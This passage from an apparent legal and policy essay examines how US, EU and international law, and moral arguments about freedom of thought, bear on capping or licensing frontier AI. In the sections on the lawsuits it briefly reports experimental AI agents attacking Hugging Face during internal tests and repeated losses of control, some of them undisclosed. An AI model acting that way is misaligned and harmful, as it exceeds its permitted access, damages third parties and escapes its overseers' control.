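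Developers could also rely on an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which an even-handed law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* still accepted this test, while three in the majority doubted that judges can weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections. Developers would argue that one state's cap shuts them out of a large market and barely protects anyone, since rivals elsewhere will build the same model. California could answer this argument better than Vermont, because many leading developers have their headquarters in California.

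State rules are easier to challenge in court when they conflict. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. Caps at different levels don't conflict in this way, because a model below the lowest cap is legal everywhere. Opponents mostly fear that the strictest large state would set the limit for the whole country. After *Ross*, that complaint has a better chance in Congress than in court.

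### Can the federal government override the states?

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law that would preempt, or override, state law. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on interstate-commerce grounds, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration still has to win in court or persuade Congress to preempt state laws. New York and Illinois both enacted frontier AI laws after the order.

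The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 4, 2026, would have gone much further. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI. They therefore could not have capped compute or required a license for training, but perhaps could have required one for public access. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Representative Trahan's office listed California's training-data law, which xAI is challenging, among the laws the draft would override.

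The June draft was the third attempt in Congress to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an effort to add similar language to the annual defense bill also failed. Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups also opposed it.

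The three-year suspension never became law. Of the later proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act would let states set stricter rules, while the Senate's September draft would override state AI laws. Sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

### Refusing land and electricity

States and cities can also make frontier AI harder to build by refusing to permit data centers. New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill in June 2026, but it needed the governor's signature to become law. On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited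 utility bills, water use and air pollution.

Local governments ordinarily regulate land use. The Supreme Court approved zoning in 1926, and courts generally uphold a land-use rule if it has a rational basis. A moratorium on data centers applies to buildings inside the state, so it raises few interstate-commerce problems as long as it treats local and outside companies alike. It also doesn't require officials to judge what a model expresses. Landowners would not easily win compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

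A state moratorium on data centers might survive even if Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. Federal law left nuclear safety to federal regulators, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because it accepted that California's concern was cost. A state could similarly defend a data-center moratorium as protection for its electricity customers. Cities are less secure because their powers come from the state, and the legislature can withdraw them. Missoula's dispute over Montana's right-to-compute law shows how a state law can obstruct a city.

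But land-use rules limit AI capability only loosely, because they govern where companies put computers and not what they do with them. A moratorium may stop a hospital's data center along with a frontier developer's, and it usually leaves existing sites running. Suppose a company already owns 100,000 chips like those in the European Commission's example, and each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The site needs

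100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts.

If the company switches to chips that do twice as much work per watt, the same building with the same power supply can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days instead of 23. Developers can also build in another state or country. Local refusals would slow the whole industry only if enough places refused to make suitable sites or electricity scarce.

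### Asking a judge to stop development

Some plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict AI development directly, using general laws against unfair business practices.

| Lawsuit | Main order sought | Hardest obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits against five AI developers | No further development of the most advanced models | A judge would be making national policy |
| California against OpenAI | An end to unsafe testing and misleading claims | The judge must decide which safeguards are adequate |
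| Florida against OpenAI | No new models without independent safeguards | Most of the work happens outside Florida |
| Eight states against OpenAI | No self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values | No one has an agreed test for this |

#### The nonprofits' case

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a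 whole community shares.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The hacking claim has the firmest basis, because breaking into computers is already illegal. No California statute forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that the work is unfair or a nuisance.

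The nonprofits must also show standing, a sufficient stake in the case to bring it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, as long as the spending was separate from the costs of the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter, which may be one reason the nonprofits sued in a state court. For the nuisance claim, they must also show a special injury that the general public did not suffer.

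Causation is probably harder to prove. The nonprofits must connect their losses to each of the five companies and, to get a court order, show that future harm is likely enough to justify one. They quote the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That estimate makes it awkward for Anthropic to dismiss the danger as speculation, though it doesn't identify which company would cause the harm.

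Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing it could poison children. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it did not want judges to regulate products in this way. The California precedent helps the nonprofits, but it involved paint that had already harmed children, and much of the harm they fear from AI has not happened yet.

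If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to write an order clear enough for the companies to follow. It would need a threshold measured in FLOP or test scores, a rule on further training of existing models, and a condition for lifting the ban. The judge would in effect be drafting a capability cap, without help from an expert agency or power over rivals outside the case. The companies would also raise the free-speech objections that a cap passed by Congress would face.

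The companies' best defense may be that this decision belongs to the legislature. In 1999 the California Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something the legislature has permitted. California's frontier law requires disclosure and does not prohibit large training runs. The nonprofits can answer that the same ruling distinguished permitting an activity from merely failing to ban it. But California appeals courts have advised judges to stay out of cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. A complete halt therefore looks unlikely, though a judge might forbid conduct that leads to hacking.

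#### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

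Standing is not a serious obstacle, because California law lets the attorney general bring these claims without having lost money. Causation is easier to show than in the nonprofits' case, since the attack has already happened and OpenAI admits that its agents carried it out. OpenAI could still argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public. The state answers that a similar failure could threaten anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

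Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

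That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could also count misleading statements, which might produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

An order to contain and monitor experimental agents would leave OpenAI free to train a larger model under better safeguards. The judge would therefore be enforcing a standard of care, as courts routinely do, but would still have to decide which technical measures are good enough. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and may argue that an order is no longer necessary. Courts are wary of that argument because a company that voluntarily stops a practice can resume it.

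OpenAI also objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable argument for a law covering the whole industry, but a weak defense against a claim that OpenAI itself broke the law.

#### Conditional bans sought by other states

Florida is seeking a stronger order than California is. On September 28 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The request is part of a June lawsuit under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would in effect need a license, and a court would decide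 whether it had met the conditions.

According to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government "to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it supports policies for the entire industry, which is different from accepting an order that lets its competitors carry on.

Florida also faces a geographic problem. A Florida judge can stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT to Floridians, but an order against training in other states would resemble the regulation of out-of-state activity that *Ross* left open to challenge. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October face the same difficulty. They want to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Because there is no agreed way to show this, the condition could amount to a ban.

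The companies would take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Bot Mutiny relays a CBS News report of a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so. A law requiring all of them to slow down would greatly reduce this risk, because each would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with competitors.

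## What do European and international human-rights law allow?

European and international human-rights law probably allows a government to license powerful AI models. It may also allow a cap, if the government has credible evidence of serious danger and no milder rule would work as well. Compared with the United States, developers and users can more easily show that a limit affects one of their rights, but the government can also more easily justify the limit.

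The American dispute over whether model weights are speech would matter less in Europe. In 1990 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Autronic, a Swiss electronics company, after the Swiss authorities refused to let it show trade fair visitors Soviet television received by satellite dish. The court held that freedom of expression covers the means of receiving information as well as the content, because a limit on the means also limits what people can receive. By the same reasoning, a user could probably challenge a ban on a chatbot without proving that anyone speaks through it, and the main dispute would be over whether the ban was proportionate.

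| Instrument | Relevant rights | May governments limit them? | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter | Expression, research, business | Yes, if proportionate | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Expression | Yes, if necessary in a democratic society | 46 European states, including the UK |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Thought and expression | Thought never, expression yes | The US and all EU states; China has signed but not ratified |
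| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Benefits of science, freedom of research | Yes, if proportionate | China and all EU states; the US has signed but not ratified |

### Rights under the EU Charter

The current text of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) lists the rights that EU laws must respect. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, which a novelist could invoke after losing access to a model used for research. Article 13 says scientific research "shall be free of constraint", which a university laboratory could cite to defend a training run. A commercial developer would also rely on Article 16, the freedom to conduct a business.

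Governments can limit all of these rights, despite the wording of Article 13. Article 52(1) requires any limit to have a basis in law and to respect the essence of the right. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate, and must genuinely serve the rights of others or a public interest that the EU recognizes.

The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. If France capped training runs on its own authority, developers might have to rely on the French constitution and the European Convention instead. The AI Act would also be an obstacle for France. According to its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it authorizes them to. France would probably have to defend the cap as a matter of national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states.

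### Why the business right gives way

Article 16 protects companies less than its place beside free expression suggests. The best illustration is *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Sky spent several million euros a year on its exclusive right to show Europa League soccer in Austria. The public broadcaster ORF wanted clips for its news programs and had at first agreed to pay €700 a minute. But an EU directive limited Sky's charge to the extra cost of giving ORF access to its satellite signal, which was zero.

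The court accepted that this rule interfered with Sky's freedom to set its prices and choose its customers. But Article 16 recognizes that freedom only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", a qualification that Articles 11 and 13 lack. The court concluded that public authorities may limit business in a broad range of ways. Sky could still broadcast its matches and sell the rights, and ORF could use only clips of up to 90 seconds in general news programs.

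The court also considered a milder rule that would have made ORF contribute to the price of the rights. It rejected this because some broadcasters might have gone without clips, and the public would have seen less news. A company can therefore rely on a milder alternative only if it would achieve the aim equally well. The court could have decided otherwise, since the German and Austrian constitutional courts had both considered free access of this kind disproportionate.

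Sky's property claim failed because the company signed its contract in August 2009, after the directive had entered into force. A developer that trained its model after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would have a similar problem.

### Withdrawing a model, step by step

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can take a model off the EU market. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman publicly raised this possibility on September 11, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. The Commission began with a milder power, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

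Suppose an American company sells Europeans access to a model that can break into hospital networks. The European Commission's evaluators find that the model's safeguards fail in one in twenty attempts, and the Commission tells the company to withdraw the model.

The withdrawal has a basis in law. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page allows the Commission to "request" a withdrawal where this is "necessary and appropriate", and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission may request safeguards against a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to withdrawal, so the developer could object that the trigger for the most severe measure is the least clearly defined. A court would probably read a similar condition into the power rather than strike it down.

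The essence of the rights would remain intact, because the company could keep selling its other models and the public could use competing ones. A ban on all general-purpose AI would be much harder to defend on this point. The aim is also legitimate, since the Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public health, safety and security that can spread at scale (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*).

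Judges would then ask whether withdrawing the model is a suitable way to protect hospitals. Withdrawal would stop criminals from using European accounts, but not someone in Brazil who attacks a hospital in Madrid. A partial contribution is usually enough to meet this test. The case for withdrawal is weaker if the company has published the weights, because copies would keep circulating. The power may not cover a model used only by the company's own staff, because it applies to models supplied on the EU market. This gap matters because the Hugging Face attack came from agents in OpenAI's internal tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

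The case would probably depend on whether withdrawing the model was necessary. The company could offer to check the identity of anyone who wants help with computer security, or to disconnect the model from hacking tools. Article 93 allows the Commission to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first and make its promises binding. The Commission would struggle to justify a withdrawal if new safeguards cut the failure rate to one in 10,000, but it would have a strong case if attackers got past them within a week.

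Finally, the harm to users must not be excessive. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey, which had blocked all of Google Sites because one page insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The block also cut off Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student who kept his academic work there. Most users of the withdrawn model would, like Yıldırım, have done nothing wrong. But the Commission could cite the patients' right to life, and it could end the withdrawal as soon as the company fixed the flaw.

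The Commission would also have to follow a fair procedure. Under Article 41 of the Charter, it must hear the company before taking a measure against it, let the company see the file and give reasons for its decision. According to a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Act also applies the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety rules. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. A letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June, which by the company's account gave no details, would be difficult to defend before the EU courts in Luxembourg. The company could sue there, but the withdrawal would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

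### A flat cap in EU law

The EU has won a court case over a numerical cap on a possibly harmful product. In 2009 it limited a manganese-based fuel additive to 6 milligrams of manganese per liter, falling to 2 milligrams from 2014. The manufacturer, Afton Chemical, objected that no one had shown the additive to be dangerous at normal levels. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the limit in 2010. It ruled that lawmakers may act while the extent of a risk is still scientifically uncertain, as long as real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materializes and the measure is objective and non-discriminatory.

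A cap on training compute would resemble the fuel limit, but it would also affect expression and research, which courts protect more closely than trade. In 2014 the same court struck down a directive that made telephone companies store data on everyone's calls, because the directive seriously interfered with privacy and did not limit the interference to what was strictly necessary. EU lawmakers would therefore have to explain why a cap should stop a translation model along with a dangerous one, and why testing each model would not be enough.

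### Licenses under the European Convention

The European Convention allows more licensing than American free-speech law does. Article 10 protects expression but explicitly allows states to require licenses for broadcasting, television and cinema enterprises. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's refusal to certify *Visions of Ecstasy*, a film that the censors considered blasphemous. The US Supreme Court had ruled against Maryland's film censors three decades earlier.

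The clause covers broadcasters and cinemas, so it does not apply directly to AI developers. Even for broadcasters, the court has held that a licensing decision must meet the ordinary conditions for limiting expression. In 1993 it found that Austria had violated freedom of expression by reserving radio and television for its public broadcaster, because the country could have licensed private stations on suitable conditions instead.

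Those conditions would also govern an AI license. Article 10 lets states impose "formalities" and "conditions" on expression if the law provides for them and they are necessary in a democratic society for aims such as public safety, national security or the prevention of crime. The Convention does not prohibit all prior restraints, but the court examines them with special care. A license that rests on published safety tests and allows an appeal would have a good chance of being upheld. Article 11 of the EU Charter has at least the same meaning as Article 10 of the Convention, so the EU Court of Justice should reach a similar result.

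### Is using AI a form of thought?

Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) bars governments from limiting freedom of thought, even in an emergency. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any medium, but lets governments limit it by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or the rights of others.

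Asking a chatbot about tax law is most naturally seen as seeking information, which falls under Article 19. However, some scholars would extend Article 18 to tools that people think with. In *Freedom of thought*, a report he wrote as a UN expert on religious freedom, Shaheed (2021) collected arguments that diaries, search histories and the contents of a phone can be part of a person's thinking. He cited evidence that some people with dementia use their phones as a substitute for memory. A person who works through every decision with a chatbot could similarly claim that it is part of their thinking.

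The protection of thought is absolute, so if writing a prompt counted as thought, a government could not stop a chatbot from helping someone plan a poisoning, and police might be unable to use the conversation as evidence. Shaheed himself warned that extending absolute protection to forms of expression could complicate the work of the justice system.

Even a broad reading of Article 18 might not defeat a cap. Shaheed identified three possible protections: no one may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for those thoughts, or improperly alter them. Taking away a model does none of these things. He also discussed a possible duty on states to create good conditions for free thought, but thought it unclear what this would require. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, once relied on freedom of thought and expression when Kyrgyzstan refused to release statistics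 on the death penalty. That case was about information the state held, so it does not establish a right to a private company's product.

Freedom of thought is a better argument against surveillance than against limits on training compute. A license that required companies to send users' private conversations to the police could force people to reveal their thoughts, but a compute limit would not. Freedom of thought can also support limits on AI. Shaheed reported growing support among legal scholars for a right not to be manipulated, and a UN committee has urged states to prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's thoughts.

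### The right to science

Article 15 of the economic and social covenant gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. The main guide to its meaning is *General comment No. 25* (2020) by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant. The committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states.

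Much of the comment supports access. States should make the applications of science available without discrimination, especially those that people need to enjoy other rights, such as health. Scientists may in principle publish their results. The committee also applies a strong presumption against backward steps, such as new barriers to information on science. Banning a model that doctors already use would therefore be harder to justify than preventing the development of a new one.

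The comment also supports limits. The committee accepts restrictions that guarantee the safety and quality of products, and it links the right to science to the precautionary principle. Under that principle, states should act to prevent possible unacceptable harm before they have full scientific certainty. The committee considers harm unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. Many of the catastrophes feared from AI would qualify, but a state would still need some evidence that the danger is plausible.

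The committee applies precaution more broadly to the use of science than to research itself. A release license therefore fits the comment well, because it controls a product. A secrecy rule fits poorly, because states bear a strict burden of justification when they limit the content of research. A compute cap falls between the two. It leaves every subject open to research but denies everyone one method, and the committee includes the choice of methods in the freedom of research. States would have to choose the least restrictive rule that could reasonably achieve their aim.

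Some licensing systems also raise a problem of equal access. If a government keeps a model from the public but lets a few favored companies use it, it restricts most people while a small group benefits. The government could defend temporary access for those who repair vulnerable computer systems, but a permanent privilege would be harder to defend. The committee also warned that separate national rules on technologies such as AI would leave gaps, and called for global regulation.

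### How a treaty cap would become binding

A treaty normally binds states, not companies. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty entered into force, a developer would not automatically commit a crime by exceeding the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each country would have to make the limit part of its own law.

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve the treaty. Congress would then almost certainly need to pass a law setting penalties and giving an agency the power to inspect data centers. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court let Texas disregard an international court's ruling about a Mexican prisoner on death row, because Congress had never made such rulings enforceable in American courts. A treaty also cannot override the Constitution, so developers could still bring a free-speech challenge. The need for a law from Congress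 also limits what users can gain from existing treaties, since the Senate approved the civil-rights covenant in 1992 on the understanding that individuals could not enforce it directly in American courts.

Britain likewise needs an act of Parliament to give a treaty domestic effect. In the Netherlands, a sufficiently precise treaty rule can bind people directly once parliament has approved the treaty and the government has published it. Even there, penalties would require a law.

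If the EU itself joined the treaty, the cap would bind its institutions and member states, but the EU's Court of Justice could still review the EU law implementing it. In 2008 the court ruled for Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the UN Security Council had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The EU had not disclosed the evidence against him or given him a hearing. A developer ordered to shut down a cluster could similarly demand the evidence against it, even if the order came from an international body.

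### When approval also covers politics

China's filing system controls political content as well as safety. A government can often justify testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons under Article 19, because the test protects life and security. But the article does not allow restrictions meant to shield a ruling party from criticism. The Human Rights Committee wrote in 2011 that governments may never use the article's exceptions to silence advocates of multiparty democracy or human rights.

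Combining the two kinds of review also makes the safety part less trustworthy. If officials can refuse a model for either reason, a developer may not know whether to fix the model's answers about viruses or those about the government. Political control could even threaten freedom of thought. To identify improper manipulation, Shaheed suggested asking, among other things, whether someone uses unequal power to promote one narrative and exclude others. A state that decides what every licensed chatbot may say about the country's history could fit that description.

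China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so its citizens cannot hold the government to Article 19, which protects freedom of expression. It has ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, and the committee that monitors that covenant calls for an end to censorship that undermines access to scientific knowledge. The right to science covers only part of chatbot censorship, however, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests may still answer every question about chemistry.

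## Is there a moral right to build or use powerful AI?

People have a moral right to use AI to think, but that right protects the tools they already rely on much more than models no one has built. A government needs a strong reason to take away a chatbot that millions of people use for reading and writing. A weaker reason can justify stopping companies from training a more powerful model, but the government still needs a reason, especially if officials or a few companies could keep such a model for themselves.

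A moral right is a claim that other people ought to respect whether or not the law protects it, so repealing Montana's Right to Compute Act would not end any moral right to compute.

### The argument from freedom of thought

The argument for open access to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a right to think freely.
2. This right covers the tools people think with, as well as what happens in their heads.
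3. AI is one of those tools.
4. A capability cap withholds AI from people.
5. A cap therefore wrongs them unless the government can strongly justify it.

Hardly anyone denies that people have a right to think freely. It is harder to show that this right extends to the tools they think with. *Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech*, an unsigned web page, argues that it does by imagining a country that protects free speech only for the unaided voice and denies people the right to publish or use a telephone. Free speech would be worth little there. If thinking also depends on tools, a government could make freedom of thought worth just as little by restricting those tools, without punishing anyone for an idea.

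This is a good argument for protecting tools of thought in general, but a weaker one against a cap. A government that seizes printing presses stops people from publishing, but if it only limits the speed of new presses, people can still use the old ones. Similarly, to "withhold AI" could mean taking away a model that people use today or preventing the development of a new one.

The web page also claims that the United Nations declared internet access a fundamental human right in 2016. That year's resolution condemned governments that deliberately cut off or disrupt access to information online. This narrower protection fits the withdrawal of an existing chatbot much better than a limit on future ones.

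### Can a chatbot be part of someone's mind?

The most ambitious defense of a right to thinking tools comes from the philosophy of mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples was the video game Tetris, in which players must judge whether a falling shape fits a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, so players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

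Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They added that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

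Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) work out in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* what this would mean for a right against interference with one's mind. If the theory is correct, someone who tears the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could violate that right, much as if they had altered Inga's brain. Tesink and colleagues do not endorse the theory, and they stress that it would protect only objects that function as mental states.

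A chatbot probably does not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Otto's notebook meets them because he almost always consults it when it is relevant, finds the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was necessary. They expected the internet to fail these conditions for most people. A chatbot on a phone is easy to reach, and some people consult it constantly, but it makes mistakes, so a sensible user checks its answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". The people with the best claim that a chatbot is part of their mind would therefore be those who believe whatever it tells them, which is awkward for the rights argument.

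Looser theories avoid this problem. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold use the term "AI extenders" for systems so closely tied to a person's thinking that removing them would take away abilities the person had gained. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since argued that generative AI can in principle extend the mind if people are careful about what they delegate to it.

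Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that even if a chatbot only supports someone's thinking and is not part of their mind, whoever disrupts that support owes a justification in proportion to the loss. They point to neurodivergent users who think more easily in long exchanges with a chatbot, where they do not have to read faces or hide their usual manner. An estimated 800,000 users lost GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it in 2026. Bye and Kuhlmann complain that critics treated the users' protests as a sign of unhealthy dependence and ignored what they had lost.

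A company made that decision, and Bye and Kuhlmann write about how companies design chatbots, not about capability caps. But their reasoning would also apply to a government that withdrew a model after years of use. It applies much less to Fable, which had been public for only three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. It does not apply to a model that a cap stops anyone from building, because no one could have come to depend on it.

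### Cognitive liberty

But dependence can't be the only thing that matters. If a government banned notebooks, it would wrong Otto and also people newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's, who don't yet depend on a notebook but should be free to buy one from a willing seller.

Cognitive liberty seems to offer a freedom to use powerful AI, but authors define it differently. *AI as IA* (2025) defines it narrowly as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes, and switching off a chatbot does not interfere with those. Farahany (2023), in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, starts from the broader idea of self-determination and includes a right to use technologies that change our brains if we choose.

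Critics can answer that a right to be left alone forbids people to take Otto's notebook but does not oblige anyone to invent a better one. Supporters of open access can fairly reply that a cap stops a willing developer from building a model that customers want to use. The critics' point therefore defeats a demand that someone supply stronger AI, but not a complaint that the government is preventing it. Still, a cap leaves the customers' minds and present tools alone and interferes mainly with the developer, so the customers' complaint is weaker than Otto's would be if someone took his notebook.

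OpenAI (2025) claimed more in its proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for "freedom of intelligence", defined as "the freedom to access and benefit from AI as it advances". The words "as it advances" extend this freedom to future AI. OpenAI wanted to protect it from both autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Yet in the same proposals, OpenAI asked the US government to use export controls to protect America's lead in AI, which would keep some people abroad from benefiting. A company may reasonably want both, but a freedom that depends on where someone lives is a national policy goal rather than a human right.

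Cognitive liberty can also justify limits on AI companies. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, warns that a handful of corporations are building products that steer what people think and feel. Radsch wants more competition, as well as laws that forbid manipulation and make AI agents act in their users' interests. Farahany's definition also includes protection from unwanted interference, and her essay endorses safeguards. A rule against manipulative chatbots would leave people with fewer products to choose from but more control over their own thinking. Anyone who invokes cognitive liberty against a regulation therefore has to show how that rule affects people's control over their minds.

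### Four claims to AI

People who assert a right to AI may mean the freedom to use existing models, to run their own copy of one, or to build new ones. They may also mean that others should be allowed to keep developing more capable models that the claimants would benefit from. Comparing AI to a library, encryption, a gun and a recipe for a pathogen helps show how strong each claim is.

#### Using existing models

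People use chatbots, like public libraries, to learn and to work things out. Closing a library would wrong its readers even if one of them had used a chemistry book to make a bomb, because most readers did nothing like that and the librarians could have kept a few books behind the desk.

Suppose, though, that the library owned a complete recipe for a pathogen that could kill millions of people. Reading it would be an act of thought, yet no reader would have a right to it, because other people would bear the risk. A means of thinking can therefore be too dangerous to hand out. But the librarians would only have to remove the recipe. Similarly, if a model's danger lies in a few answers that its developer can reliably block, a government should require that before it takes away the whole model.

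It also matters whether dangerous information is available elsewhere, because withholding what anyone can look up protects no one. In one exercise, students at MIT used AI to look for ways to make a biological weapon. Farahany (2025), in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, relays a reply from Daniel Ho of Stanford that much of what the students found was also on Wikipedia. That reply applies better to the early chatbots in the exercise than to a newer model that can correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory.

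#### Running one's own copy

People who encrypt their messages do not have to trust a company or the police to keep them private. Someone who runs a model at home can likewise ask about an illness or a political doubt without leaving a record on a company's server. No one else can retire the model or change its answers. These are serious interests, and a private copy also offers some protection from the corporate manipulation that Radsch describes.

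The comparison with encryption fails for the most capable models. Encryption can hide a crime, but a model without safeguards can carry out part of one, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Farahany points out that models also differ from older dangerous technologies such as uranium, because people who download a model can improve it and release the new version. Farahany presents this as a difficulty for restrictions, since other countries may keep improving models that Americans stop publishing. It also makes releasing a dangerous model riskier than it first appears, because others can make the model more dangerous.

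The claim to a private copy is therefore strong for an ordinary model and weak for one that could help kill thousands of people. A user who can't have the strongest model can still run a smaller one at home, which protects their privacy just as well but helps them less.

#### Building new models

A student who trains a small model on medieval poetry is exercising freedom of inquiry, much as Bernstein did when he wrote his encryption program, so a government would need a very good reason to interfere.

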